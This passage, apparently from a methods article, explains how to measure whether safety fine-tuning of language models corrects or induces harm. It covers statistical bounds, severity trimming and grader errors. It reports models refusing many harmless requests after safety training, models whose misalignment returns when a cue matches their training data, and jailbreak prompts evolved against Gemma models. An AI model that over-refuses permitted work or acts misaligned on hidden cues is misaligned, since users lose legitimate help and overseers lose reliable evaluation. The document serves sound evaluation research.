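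Chance changes also appear in real tests. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, ran one checkpoint of OLMo 3, an openly released language model, twice on the same 436 harmful requests with the same settings. The model was meant to choose the most likely token every time. A judge model labelled 13 answers (3.0%) unsafe in one run and 17 (3.9%) in the other. At least four requests therefore had a safe answer in one run and an unsafe one in the other, with no training in between.

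In another test by Latif and colleagues, a model with extra safety training looked 3.0 points worse than the original on one run and 5.5 points better on a second. For their main results, they sampled eight answers per prompt.

An evaluator can correct for testing many prompts with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 prompts, the threshold is 0.00005. With 20 answers per model, a prompt that drew no harmful answers before fine-tuning would need at least 12 afterwards for the increase to be significant in a one-sided exact test. The correction prevents most false alarms but would miss a rise from 0% to 20%.

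Fresh samples make the test more sensitive. The evaluator can use the first answers to choose the 20 prompts with the largest apparent rises, then collect 100 new answers per prompt from each model. With only 20 tests, the threshold is 0.0025. If the untreated model gives no harmful answers to a prompt, nine harmful answers out of 100 from the safety-tuned model are enough to meet that threshold. This takes 4,000 extra answers, a tenth of the number in the first round.

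If the evaluator only wants to know whether fine-tuning caused any harm, they can pool the new answers to all the chosen prompts and run a single test. Pooling can detect small increases in harm across many prompts, but it doesn't identify which prompts got worse.

Latif and colleagues have published data that would allow a pooled test. They fine-tuned VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, rewarding it for refusing the harmful ones and helping with the harmless ones. On 200 other harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers fell from 15.4% to 9.9%. Given these rates, the correction rate is between 36% and 100%, and the induced share is between 0% and 9.9%.

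The released data also include the label for each of the eight answers per prompt, so anyone could calculate each prompt's rate of unsafe answers and look for rises. With a Bonferroni correction for 200 prompts, a prompt with no unsafe answers before fine-tuning would show a significant rise only if all eight were unsafe afterwards, so pooling across prompts would work better.

### Harm that needs a cue

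A rise is easy to miss if it happens only on prompts with a particular feature. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for such features in models at risk of emergent misalignment, which can follow training on insecure code. They tested three ways to prevent or remove it:

- mixing harmless data into the training set
- training on harmless data afterwards
- inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected.

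All three greatly reduced misalignment on standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But misaligned answers came back when the prompt contained a cue that resembled the training data or the inoculation prompt.

For the first method, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. They asked each model eight questions and collected 100 answers to each. The overall rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for every mixture with up to 90% insecure code. When they told the models to format their answers as Python strings, the rate was 22.3% for the mixture with 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the one with 90%.

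For the second method, they trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples. Misalignment was close to zero on the standard questions and 0.41% with the Python instruction.

These results show that harm can remain in cases that a standard test doesn't cover, but they don't prove that the methods induced it. With the Python instruction, the overall rate was lower when the mixture contained less insecure code. Most of the remaining harm could therefore be persistent relative to a model trained on the insecure code with no remedy. It would be induced relative to GPT-4o before any of this training, which showed no misalignment on this test.

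Adding harmless data sometimes increased the rate of misaligned answers to individual questions. One such question offered to grant the model a single wish. With the Python instruction, the models gave more misaligned answers to it when the mixture contained more harmless data and less insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three mixtures to check that this wasn't noise, and the 95% intervals for the highest and lowest rates did not overlap.

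Inoculation prompting produced a much larger rise. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The 90 questions all contained the same formatting instruction, and a model trained this way can take on the Hitler persona when a prompt includes that instruction. To inoculate the model, they added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. They then asked the models for their names in prompts that included the formatting instruction.

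| System prompt during the test | Share of answers naming Hitler, no inoculation | Share of answers naming Hitler, with inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | At most 1% in seven of ten models |
| The inoculation prompt | 0% | Nearly 100% |

In the second row, the harm rate rose from zero to almost 100%, so nearly every answer is an induced harm and monotonicity fails for this method.

The inoculation prompt would rarely appear in a user's conversation, but other wordings also triggered the persona. Some inoculated models, for example, took it on when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Results varied widely between training seeds, and models trained with a different inoculation prompt responded to a much narrower range of cues.

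All these experiments used small-scale fine-tuning, and none trained a model to refuse harmful requests. They show that a method meant to reduce bad behaviour can create it on some prompts, but they don't measure how often ordinary safety fine-tuning does so. More realistic training weakened the effect. In a separate experiment with false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when given the inoculation prompt after training on another model's answers, and 11.6% after training on its own.

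### Which prompts the bounds cover

Suppose an evaluator tests the inoculated model without any system prompt, and its harm rate falls from 31% to 0%. For that test set, the bounds correctly give a correction rate of exactly 100% and an induced share of exactly zero. But if 1% of real prompts contain the inoculation prompt and nearly all of these now get a harmful answer, about 1% of all answers in real use are induced harms.

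The bounds apply only to the population of prompts the evaluator sampled. Collecting more answers to the same prompts makes the estimates for that population more precise but provides no information about other populations.

Sampling prompts from real use can find common cues but will probably miss rare ones. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the cue, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none. A targeted search is more likely to find the cue, and a single confirmed rise in harm is enough to refute monotonicity. The search doesn't measure how common induced harm is, but the evaluator could estimate that by counting how often the cue appears in real conversations.

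Dubiński and colleagues warn that someone who doesn't know what the bad training data looked like is unlikely to guess the cues. A developer who keeps records of the training data can search for the cues more easily than an outside evaluator can.

### Training stages and model generations

Average harm rates can also rise when a stage of training induces more harm than it corrects. Latif and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 checkpoints after each stage of training. One branch of the model answers directly (Instruct) and the other reasons first (Think). The team used harmful requests from two test sets, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, and graded one final answer per request.

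| Checkpoint | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, shared by both branches | 39.0% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| After preference training | 5.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the fall. In the Instruct branch, the SORRY-Bench rates imply that its correction rate is between 92% and 100% and that it induces harm on at most 3.0% of requests. Some of the fall may come from the test format, because the base model received each request as plain text to continue, while the later checkpoints received it as a chat message.

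Preference training then raised the unsafe rate in both branches. In the Instruct branch, the AILuminate rate rose by 4.1 points, so this stage caused harm on at least 4.1% of the requests. That rise is about four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The SORRY-Bench rate rose by 2.3 points, which is less than two standard errors.

Preference training has aims besides safety, so the rise doesn't show that safety data caused harm. To test that, someone would have to repeat the stage without its safety data and compare the resulting models.

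Comparisons between generations of a model are even weaker evidence. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations of Google's Gemma models. A search program evolved jailbreak prompts against each model by combining attack strategies, text encodings and harmful requests, and kept the most successful attack for each combination. Mitra ran this search three times per model and also tried 400 harmful requests without evolving them.

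| Share of prompts that drew a harmful answer | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved attacks | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Original requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

With three runs per model, Mitra's test could not give a p-value below 0.10, so Mitra doesn't claim that the differences between evolved attacks are statistically significant. Gemma 3 did score worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run.

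These differences don't measure the effect of safety training, because no model in the table is a copy of another with the safety training left out. The generations differ in size, architecture and training data. Gemma 3 was also the first generation that could process images. Mitra suspects this may have disrupted its safety training, but changes to the training recipe could also explain the result.

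The evolved attacks add another problem, because each model faced different prompts. The original requests were the same for every model, and the results on them suggest that replacing Gemma 2 with Gemma 3 would induce harm on at least 6% of them. However, that figure describes a switch between two products and doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

Retesting old failures would have been misleading here too, because attacks evolved against the other generations succeeded only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3, compared with 33.7% for attacks evolved against Gemma 3 itself.

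### Bounds on refusals outside the target stratum

Fine-tuning may also make the model refuse where the untreated model would have answered harmlessly. The overall rates limit how many such refusals there can be.

Suppose the untreated model is harmful in 100 of 1,000 answers, and the safety-tuned model refuses 250 times. At most 100 of these refusals can fall in the target stratum, so at least 150 fall among the other 900 units, a refusal rate of at least 16.7%. If none fall in the target stratum, the rate among the other units is 250 out of 900, or 27.8%.

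In general, let r1 be the safety-tuned model's overall refusal rate. Its refusal rate among units with Y(0) = 0 is between

max(0, (r1 − p0)/(1 − p0)) and min(1, r1/(1 − p0)).

This range doesn't require monotonicity or principal ignorability. Knowing p1 as well wouldn't narrow it.

To find how much refusals rose, we also need the untreated model's refusal rate in the same group. We can calculate it exactly because a refusal is a harmless answer, so all of the untreated model's refusals are in the group. If r0 is its overall refusal rate, the rate in the group is r0/(1 − p0). If it refused 45 of the 900 units, or 5%, then refusals among units that would have been harmless without fine-tuning rose by between 11.7 and 22.8 percentage points, so fine-tuning also affected units outside the target stratum.

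If the overall refusal rate rises by more than the original harm rate (r1 − r0 > p0), the lower end of this range is above zero, so some of the new refusals must replace harmless answers. In the example, the refusal rate rose by 20.5 points, which is more than the original harm rate of 10%.

As with the correction rate, applying the formula to each prompt or type of prompt and averaging the results can narrow the range. On a prompt that the untreated model never answers harmfully, p0(x) is zero, and both ends of the range equal the refusal rate, so a test on harmless requests needs no bounds.

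### Measured refusals of harmless requests

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) compared two safety methods on 1,000 harmless requests that look harmful. Both methods disturb the model's internal activations to provoke a bad answer, then train the model to respond well anyway. One uses thousands of harmful prompts, while the other uses 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", which the model learns to disagree with.

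The original model, Qwen3-8B, refused 53% of the harmless requests. It refused 66% after training on the personality statements and 99% after training on harmful prompts, increases of 13 and 46 points. The two methods had reduced successful attacks to similarly low levels, so a developer who looked only at harm rates would have had little reason to prefer one to the other.

The test uses these requests because widely used models tend to refuse them, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary users would be refused.

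Other researchers have found similar increases in unnecessary refusals. In *R1-ACT* (2025), safety training reduced the average harmfulness score of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters from 86.7% to 10.4%. On a test of unnecessary refusals, the share of requests the model complied with also fell, from 98.8% to 47.2%.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) offers an explanation for why safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests. The researchers tracked how training on one prompt changes a model's answers to another. Teaching the model to refuse harmful requests also made it refuse harmless ones that look harmful, because the two kinds were similar. This tendency appeared early in fine-tuning, and after safety training the model refused more than 20% of these harmless requests.

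In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained five reasoning models on 15,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. They then tested the models on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that resemble them. Because the test includes both kinds of request, we can apply the refusal formula to the results.

We calculated the last column below from their results, counting full compliance with an unsafe request as harm and only full refusals as refusals. We applied the formula separately to safe and unsafe requests.

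| Model size | Full compliance with unsafe requests | Full refusal of safe requests | Rise in refusals outside the target stratum, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 52.5% → 9.5% | 18.0% → 72.0% | 37.7 to 46.1 |
| 7B | 54.5% → 1.5% | 8.4% → 88.8% | 63.6 to 64.8 |
| 8B | 66.0% → 10.5% | 6.8% → 35.6% | 20.4 to 28.6 |
| 14B | 68.5% → 9.0% | 4.8% → 23.6% | 11.2 to 19.5 |
| 32B | 69.0% → 15.5% | 4.8% → 18.8% | 1.9 to 14.1 |

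Zhang and colleagues call the change in refusals of safe requests a "slight increase", which is hard to reconcile with the 7B model's rise from 8.4% to 88.8%. Every example in their training set ended in a refusal, so it didn't train the models to answer safe requests that look unsafe. Sampling error could account for the 32B model's lower limit of 1.9 points, although the model's refusals of safe requests clearly rose.

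For the 8B model, the overall rates alone imply that refusals outside the target stratum rose by between 20.4 and 61.9 points. Separating safe from unsafe requests lowers the upper limit to 28.6 points. The untreated model gave a harmless answer to only 68 of the 200 unsafe requests, so at most 68 of the 174 refusals of unsafe requests can fall outside the target stratum. Counting partial compliance as harm too would change the range to 15.4 to 24.1 points.

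Most of the 8B model's increase comes from safe requests, where refusals rose from 17 to 89. On unsafe requests outside the target stratum, refusals went from 49 to between 42 and 68. Refusals of these unsafe requests may not be a problem, since a developer may want the model to refuse them even if the untreated model would have answered harmlessly, so it makes sense to report refusals of safe requests separately.

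## Severity scores and grading errors

So far every answer has counted as either harmful or harmless, but a developer may also want to know whether the remaining harmful answers are milder than before. A simple check is to score each harmful answer for severity and compare the two models' averages. In the running example, suppose the untreated model's 200 harmful answers are spread evenly over severities 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the safety-tuned model's 50 harmful answers average 3. The average has risen from 2.5 to 3, so fine-tuning seems to have made harmful answers more severe.

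But the average may have risen only because fine-tuning corrected mostly the milder answers and left the other 50 unchanged, in which case no answer got worse.

### Answers that have no severity

Quality of life in Rubin's drug trial raised the same problem, because only survivors have a quality of life to measure. Statisticians call this truncation by death. Zhang and Rubin (2003), in *Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification When Some Outcomes are Truncated*, point out that the outcome of a patient who has died is undefined rather than missing, so better records couldn't recover it. Only patients who would survive under either treatment have two values to compare. Likewise, in a safety test, only the persistent stratum has a severity under both models.

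An evaluator can give harmless answers a severity of zero, an option that may not suit a medical trial. With this scoring, the average severity of all answers in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.15. This comparison doesn't involve strata and is more useful for deciding whether to release the model, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning made the answers that stayed harmful less severe.

OpenAI has published both kinds of comparison. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that rewards a model for being as helpful as the safety rules allow and penalises severe violations more than mild ones. The paper compares GPT-5 Thinking, which had this training, with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grading model rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful,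 compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the newer training makes models fail "softer". They also report severity as a share of all answers, which avoids comparing different sets of cases.

The drop from 42.7% to 14.7% has two possible explanations, both of them good news. GPT-5 may have softened its answers, giving milder ones in cases where o3's were dangerous. Or it may have stopped giving unsafe answers in the worst cases while still giving mildly unsafe answers in others.

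### Trimming bounds

Zhang and Rubin, and later Lee (2009) in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, worked out how tightly the data can bound the effect in the group whose outcomes are defined both with and without treatment. Lee studied whether Job Corps, the US training programme, raised wages, which only people with jobs have. His method assumes monotonicity, which here means that safety fine-tuning never induces harmful behaviour.

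The bounds then follow in four steps:

1. With no induced harms, every harmful answer from the safety-tuned model is persistent. The persistent stratum's average severity after fine-tuning is therefore the observed average, 3.
2. The untreated model's harmful answers are a mixture of persistent and corrected ones. The persistent share of the mixture is p1/p0, or 5/20 = 25%, which is 50 of the 200 answers.
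3. Nobody knows which 50 they are. At one extreme they are the 50 mildest, with an average severity of 1, and at the other they are the 50 most severe, with an average of 4.
4. The effect of fine-tuning on severity in the persistent stratum therefore lies between 3 − 4 = −1 and 3 − 1 = +2.

This range includes the naive rise of 0.5, but also a fall of one point and a rise of two. Lee proved that these are the tightest bounds consistent with the observed data under his assumptions. His procedure "trims" the group that contains the extra cases, which in Job Corps was the trained group whenever training had raised employment, and in a safety test is the untreated model's answers.

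The range for severity varies with the harm rate after fine-tuning in a different way from the range for the correction rate. Here is the same example with other harm rates, keeping the average severity of the remaining harmful answers at 3.

| Harm rate before and after | Share of untreated harmful answers kept | Their possible average severity | Effect on severity | Correction rate under monotonicity |
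|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% → 20% | 100% | 2.5 | +0.5 | 0% |
| 20% → 15% | 75% | 2 to 3 | 0 to +1 | 25% |
| 20% → 10% | 50% | 1.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 to +1.5 | 50% |
| 20% → 5% | 25% | 1 to 4 | −1 to +2 | 75% |

The more harm the training removes, the less we can learn about the severity of the harm that remains. Lee's results from week 90 of the Job Corps study show the opposite case. About 54% of people had no wage, but Lee could still put the effect on wages between 4.2% and 4.3%, because the width of that range depends on how many people the programme moved into or out of work, not on how many were out of work.

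The same calculation shows when the OpenAI figures would be evidence of softening. We can treat o3 as the untreated model and assume monotonicity, meaning that GPT-5 was never unsafe where o3 was safe. If GPT-5 gave half as many unsafe answers as o3, the share of serious harm among the persistent answers could have fallen by up to 71 percentage points or risen by up to 15. The bounds would rule out a rise only if unsafe answers had fallen by less than about a third. Yuan and colleagues found GPT-5 substantially safer than o3 on these prompts, so the severity figures may well be compatible with no softening. Monotonicity is also hard to defend here, because the two models differ in much more than their safety training. Yuan and colleagues found a similar shift towards milder failures in two smaller models that differed only in the type of safety training, but that comparison also included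 only unsafe answers.

### Making the range narrower or wider

Lundberg and Cho (2025), in *Non-existent outcomes in research on inequality*, apply these bounds to the effect of motherhood on wages. They assume that motherhood may take a woman out of paid work but never brings her into it, an assumption with the same direction as the one for safety fine-tuning. An ordinary regression that drops women without jobs gives an estimated effect on hourly wages close to zero, with a 95% interval from about −3% to +2%. The bounds run from roughly −15% to +14%. The regression's interval is so narrow only because it ignores the uncertainty about which women would have kept working.

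Lundberg and Cho then assume that, without children, women who would work either way would earn more on average than women who would leave work if they had children. This assumption, called mean dominance, lowers the upper bound to about +2%.

For safety fine-tuning, a similar assumption could be made in either direction. Prompts that still get harmful answers after training might be the ones that got the most severe answers before. The average severity of their answers before training would then be at least 2.5, and the effect would lie between −1 and +0.5. But a method that penalises severe violations most might remove the worst answers first, in which case that average would be at most 2.5 and the effect would lie between +0.5 and +2. A developer would need evidence about the training to choose between these assumptions.

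Using features of the prompts can narrow the range with weaker assumptions. In the earlier example with two types of request, harmful answers about weapons fell from 150 to 40 and harmful insults from 50 to 10. Suppose the untreated model's insults all had severity 1 and its answers about weapons were spread evenly over 2, 3 and 4. Trimming each type separately then puts the persistent answers' average severity under the untreated model between 1.8 and 3.4. The effect on severity is therefore between −0.4 and +1.2, a range about half as wide as the original.

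Semenova (2020), in *Better Lee Bounds*, develops this approach for data with very many features. Her method needs monotonicity only within groups that share the same features, so the treatment can have opposite effects in different groups. She found that the stronger assumption, that the effect has the same direction for everyone, fails in the Job Corps data. Safety fine-tuning can violate it too, as it did for the model that answered half of its prompts less safely after training. All the harmful answers to those prompts were induced, so a comparison of severity before and after training should exclude them.

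Dropping monotonicity altogether makes the bounds much wider. With harm rates of 20% and 5%, the persistent stratum could even be empty, and then there would be no effect on severity to measure. Suppose that 25 of the 1,000 answers are persistent, and that half of the safety-tuned model's 50 harmful answers have severity 2 and half have severity 4. The evaluator must then trim both models' answers, and the effect could be anything from −2 to +3. In Lundberg and Cho's data, the range without monotonicity or mean dominance was about four times as wide as the range with monotonicity.

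### How grading errors change the harm rates

Harm rates and severity scores both depend on a grader, which in large tests is usually another language model. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) compared such a grader with human labels. People labelled 1,250 answers from two OpenAI models for four kinds of harm, giving 5,000 labels, and GPT-5 graded the same answers using a written rubric. It flagged about 70 of the 146 harmful cases and wrongly flagged 233 harmless ones. Its measured harm rate was therefore about 6.1%, twice the true rate of 2.9%, even though 93% of its severity labels were right.

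When harm is rare, false alarms distort the measured harm rate more than missed harms do, because there are many more harmless answers to misjudge. The table shows the harm rates that several graders would report if the true rates were 20% and 5%.

| Grader | Measured harm rates | Correction rate | Induced share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 20% → 5% | 75% to 100% | 0% to 5% |
| Misses 20% of harmful answers | 16% → 4% | 75% to 100% | 0% to 4% |
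| Flags 5% of harmless answers | 24% → 9.75% | 59% to 100% | 0% to 9.75% |
| Makes both errors | 20% → 8.75% | 56% to 100% | 0% to 8.75% |
| Misses 10% of harmful answers before fine-tuning and 50% after | 18% → 2.5% | 86% to 100% | 0% to 2.5% |

If the grader misses the same proportion of harmful answers from both models, the ratio of the two rates doesn't change, so neither do the bounds on the correction rate. False alarms raise the lower rate proportionally more, which makes fine-tuning look less effective. The most dangerous case for a developer, shown in the last row, is when the safety-tuned model's harmful answers are harder to recognise, because the calculated lower bound on the correction rate is then 86% when the true rate could be 75%.

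A grader may well treat the two models differently. Hu and colleagues traced 47% of GPT-5's grading errors to answers with an educational or explanatory framing, and 44% to GPT-5 reacting to particular words. A model that has learned to explain risks instead of refusing may produce more text of this kind, and so trigger more false alarms.

Errors can also reverse a comparison of severity. Suppose the table's grader that makes both errors gives false alarms a severity of 1 and misses mild and severe answers equally often. False alarms make up 20% of the answers it flags before fine-tuning and 54% afterwards. The measured average severity therefore falls from 2.2 to 1.9, although the true average rises from 2.5 to 3.

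### False corrections and false induced harms

An evaluator who pairs the two models' answers, for example by giving both models the same random numbers, can count the strata directly, but grading errors make some unchanged units look changed. Suppose fine-tuning changed none of 1,000 units, of which 200 are persistent and 800 are never harmful. The grader misses 20% of harmful answers and flags 5% of harmless ones, and its errors on the two answers in a pair are independent. The expected counts are as follows.

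| | Graded harmless after | Graded harmful after |
|---|---|---|
| **Graded harmful before** | 70 | 130 |
| **Graded harmless before** | 730 | 70 |

The evaluator would report a correction rate of 35% and 70 induced harms, all of them false. The measured harm rate is 20% for both models, so a comparison of averages would correctly find no change. The same grading errors would affect a retest of failed prompts, because some of the failures would be false alarms that disappear when the grader scores a new answer.

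If the grader instead makes the same mistake on both answers in a pair, it creates no false changes. This is likely when the answers are almost identical, but not certain, since Larsen's judge sometimes gave identical answers different labels.

Grading errors also widen the bounds that use each prompt's harm rate. In an earlier example, 15% of prompts went from always harmful to never harmful, 5% stayed always harmful and 80% stayed never harmful, which gave a correction rate of exactly 75%. If this grader erred independently on each answer, the measured harm rate would be 5% for never-harmful prompts and 80% for always-harmful ones. The bounds would then run from 56% to 85%, however many answers the evaluator collected.

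### When model graders err together

A common response is to use several graders and compare their votes. The usual statistical method, which goes back to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, can estimate each grader's error rates without any true labels. It generally assumes that, among answers with the same true label, one grader's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Language models used as graders may well make the same mistakes, because they share training data and developers sometimes train one on another's output.

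Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that without this assumption, or something to replace it, the votes provide no information about the harm rate. Whatever pattern of votes the evaluator sees, the graders might produce it equally often for harmful and harmless answers. The votes would then be unrelated to the truth, and any harm rate from 0% to 100% would fit them. Adding graders or repeating questions doesn't help. Nor does assuming that graders flag harmful answers at least as often as harmless ones, because they could still flag both equally often. A 95% confidence interval that allows for all these possibilities must cover the entire range from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time.

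Answers with known labels solve much of the problem. Suppose such a sample shows that a grader flags at least a share a of harmful answers and passes at least a share b of harmless ones. If it flags a share m of all answers, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that the true harm rate is between

max(0, (m + b − 1)/b) and min(1, m/a).

They tried this on 1,000 model responses, of which experts had judged 65% to be toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the responses. It caught 79.5% of the toxic ones and passed 87.1% of the others. These figures put the toxicity rate between 49.7% and 70.7%. Allowing for sampling error in the two accuracy figures widens the range to 46.8%–74.4%. Adding the votes of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 didn't narrow it. Storing only the number of votes for each response, and not which model cast them, would have given a range of 34.8%–73.1%.

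The range exists because the formula treats the accuracy figures as minimums. If they were exact, simple algebra would recover the harm rate:

(m + b − 1)/(a + b − 1).

With GPT-4's figures, this gives 65%. But a grader's accuracy may differ between sets of answers, so it is safer to claim only a minimum.

For safety fine-tuning, the evaluator needs limits on the harm rates both before and after. Suppose the grader flags 20% of answers before fine-tuning and 8.75% after, and the evaluator knows that it catches at least 80% of harmful answers and passes at least 95% of harmless ones from either model. The true harm rate is then between 15.8% and 25% before fine-tuning and between 3.9% and 10.9% after. Taking the lowest rate before and the highest rate after gives a correction rate of at least 31%. If the evaluator can also assume that the grader is equally accurate on both models, the minimum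 rises to 56%. Human labels could help test that assumption, but only if they cover answers from both models.

Reviewing only the flagged answers takes less work, but it gives only a lower limit on the harm rate. In the example with true rates of 20% and 5%, the grader flags about 88 of the safety-tuned model's 1,000 answers, and reviewers would find that 40 of them are harmful. Another 10 harmful answers are among the 912 that the grader passed, so reviewers would have to sample from that group as well.

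Human labels contain errors too. In the toxicity data, three human annotators agreed with the experts on 84% to 86% of responses, only slightly better than GPT-4's 82%. Hu and colleagues had two people independently label 571 of their 1,250 answers, and two more reviewers settled disagreements. One of the first two people then labelled the rest using the resulting guidance.

With labels for separate samples from each model, an evaluator can correct only the harm rates, even if the labels are perfect. To correct the counts of paired answers, the evaluator needs people to grade both answers in the same pair, or has to make an assumption about how the grader's mistakes on the two answers are related.
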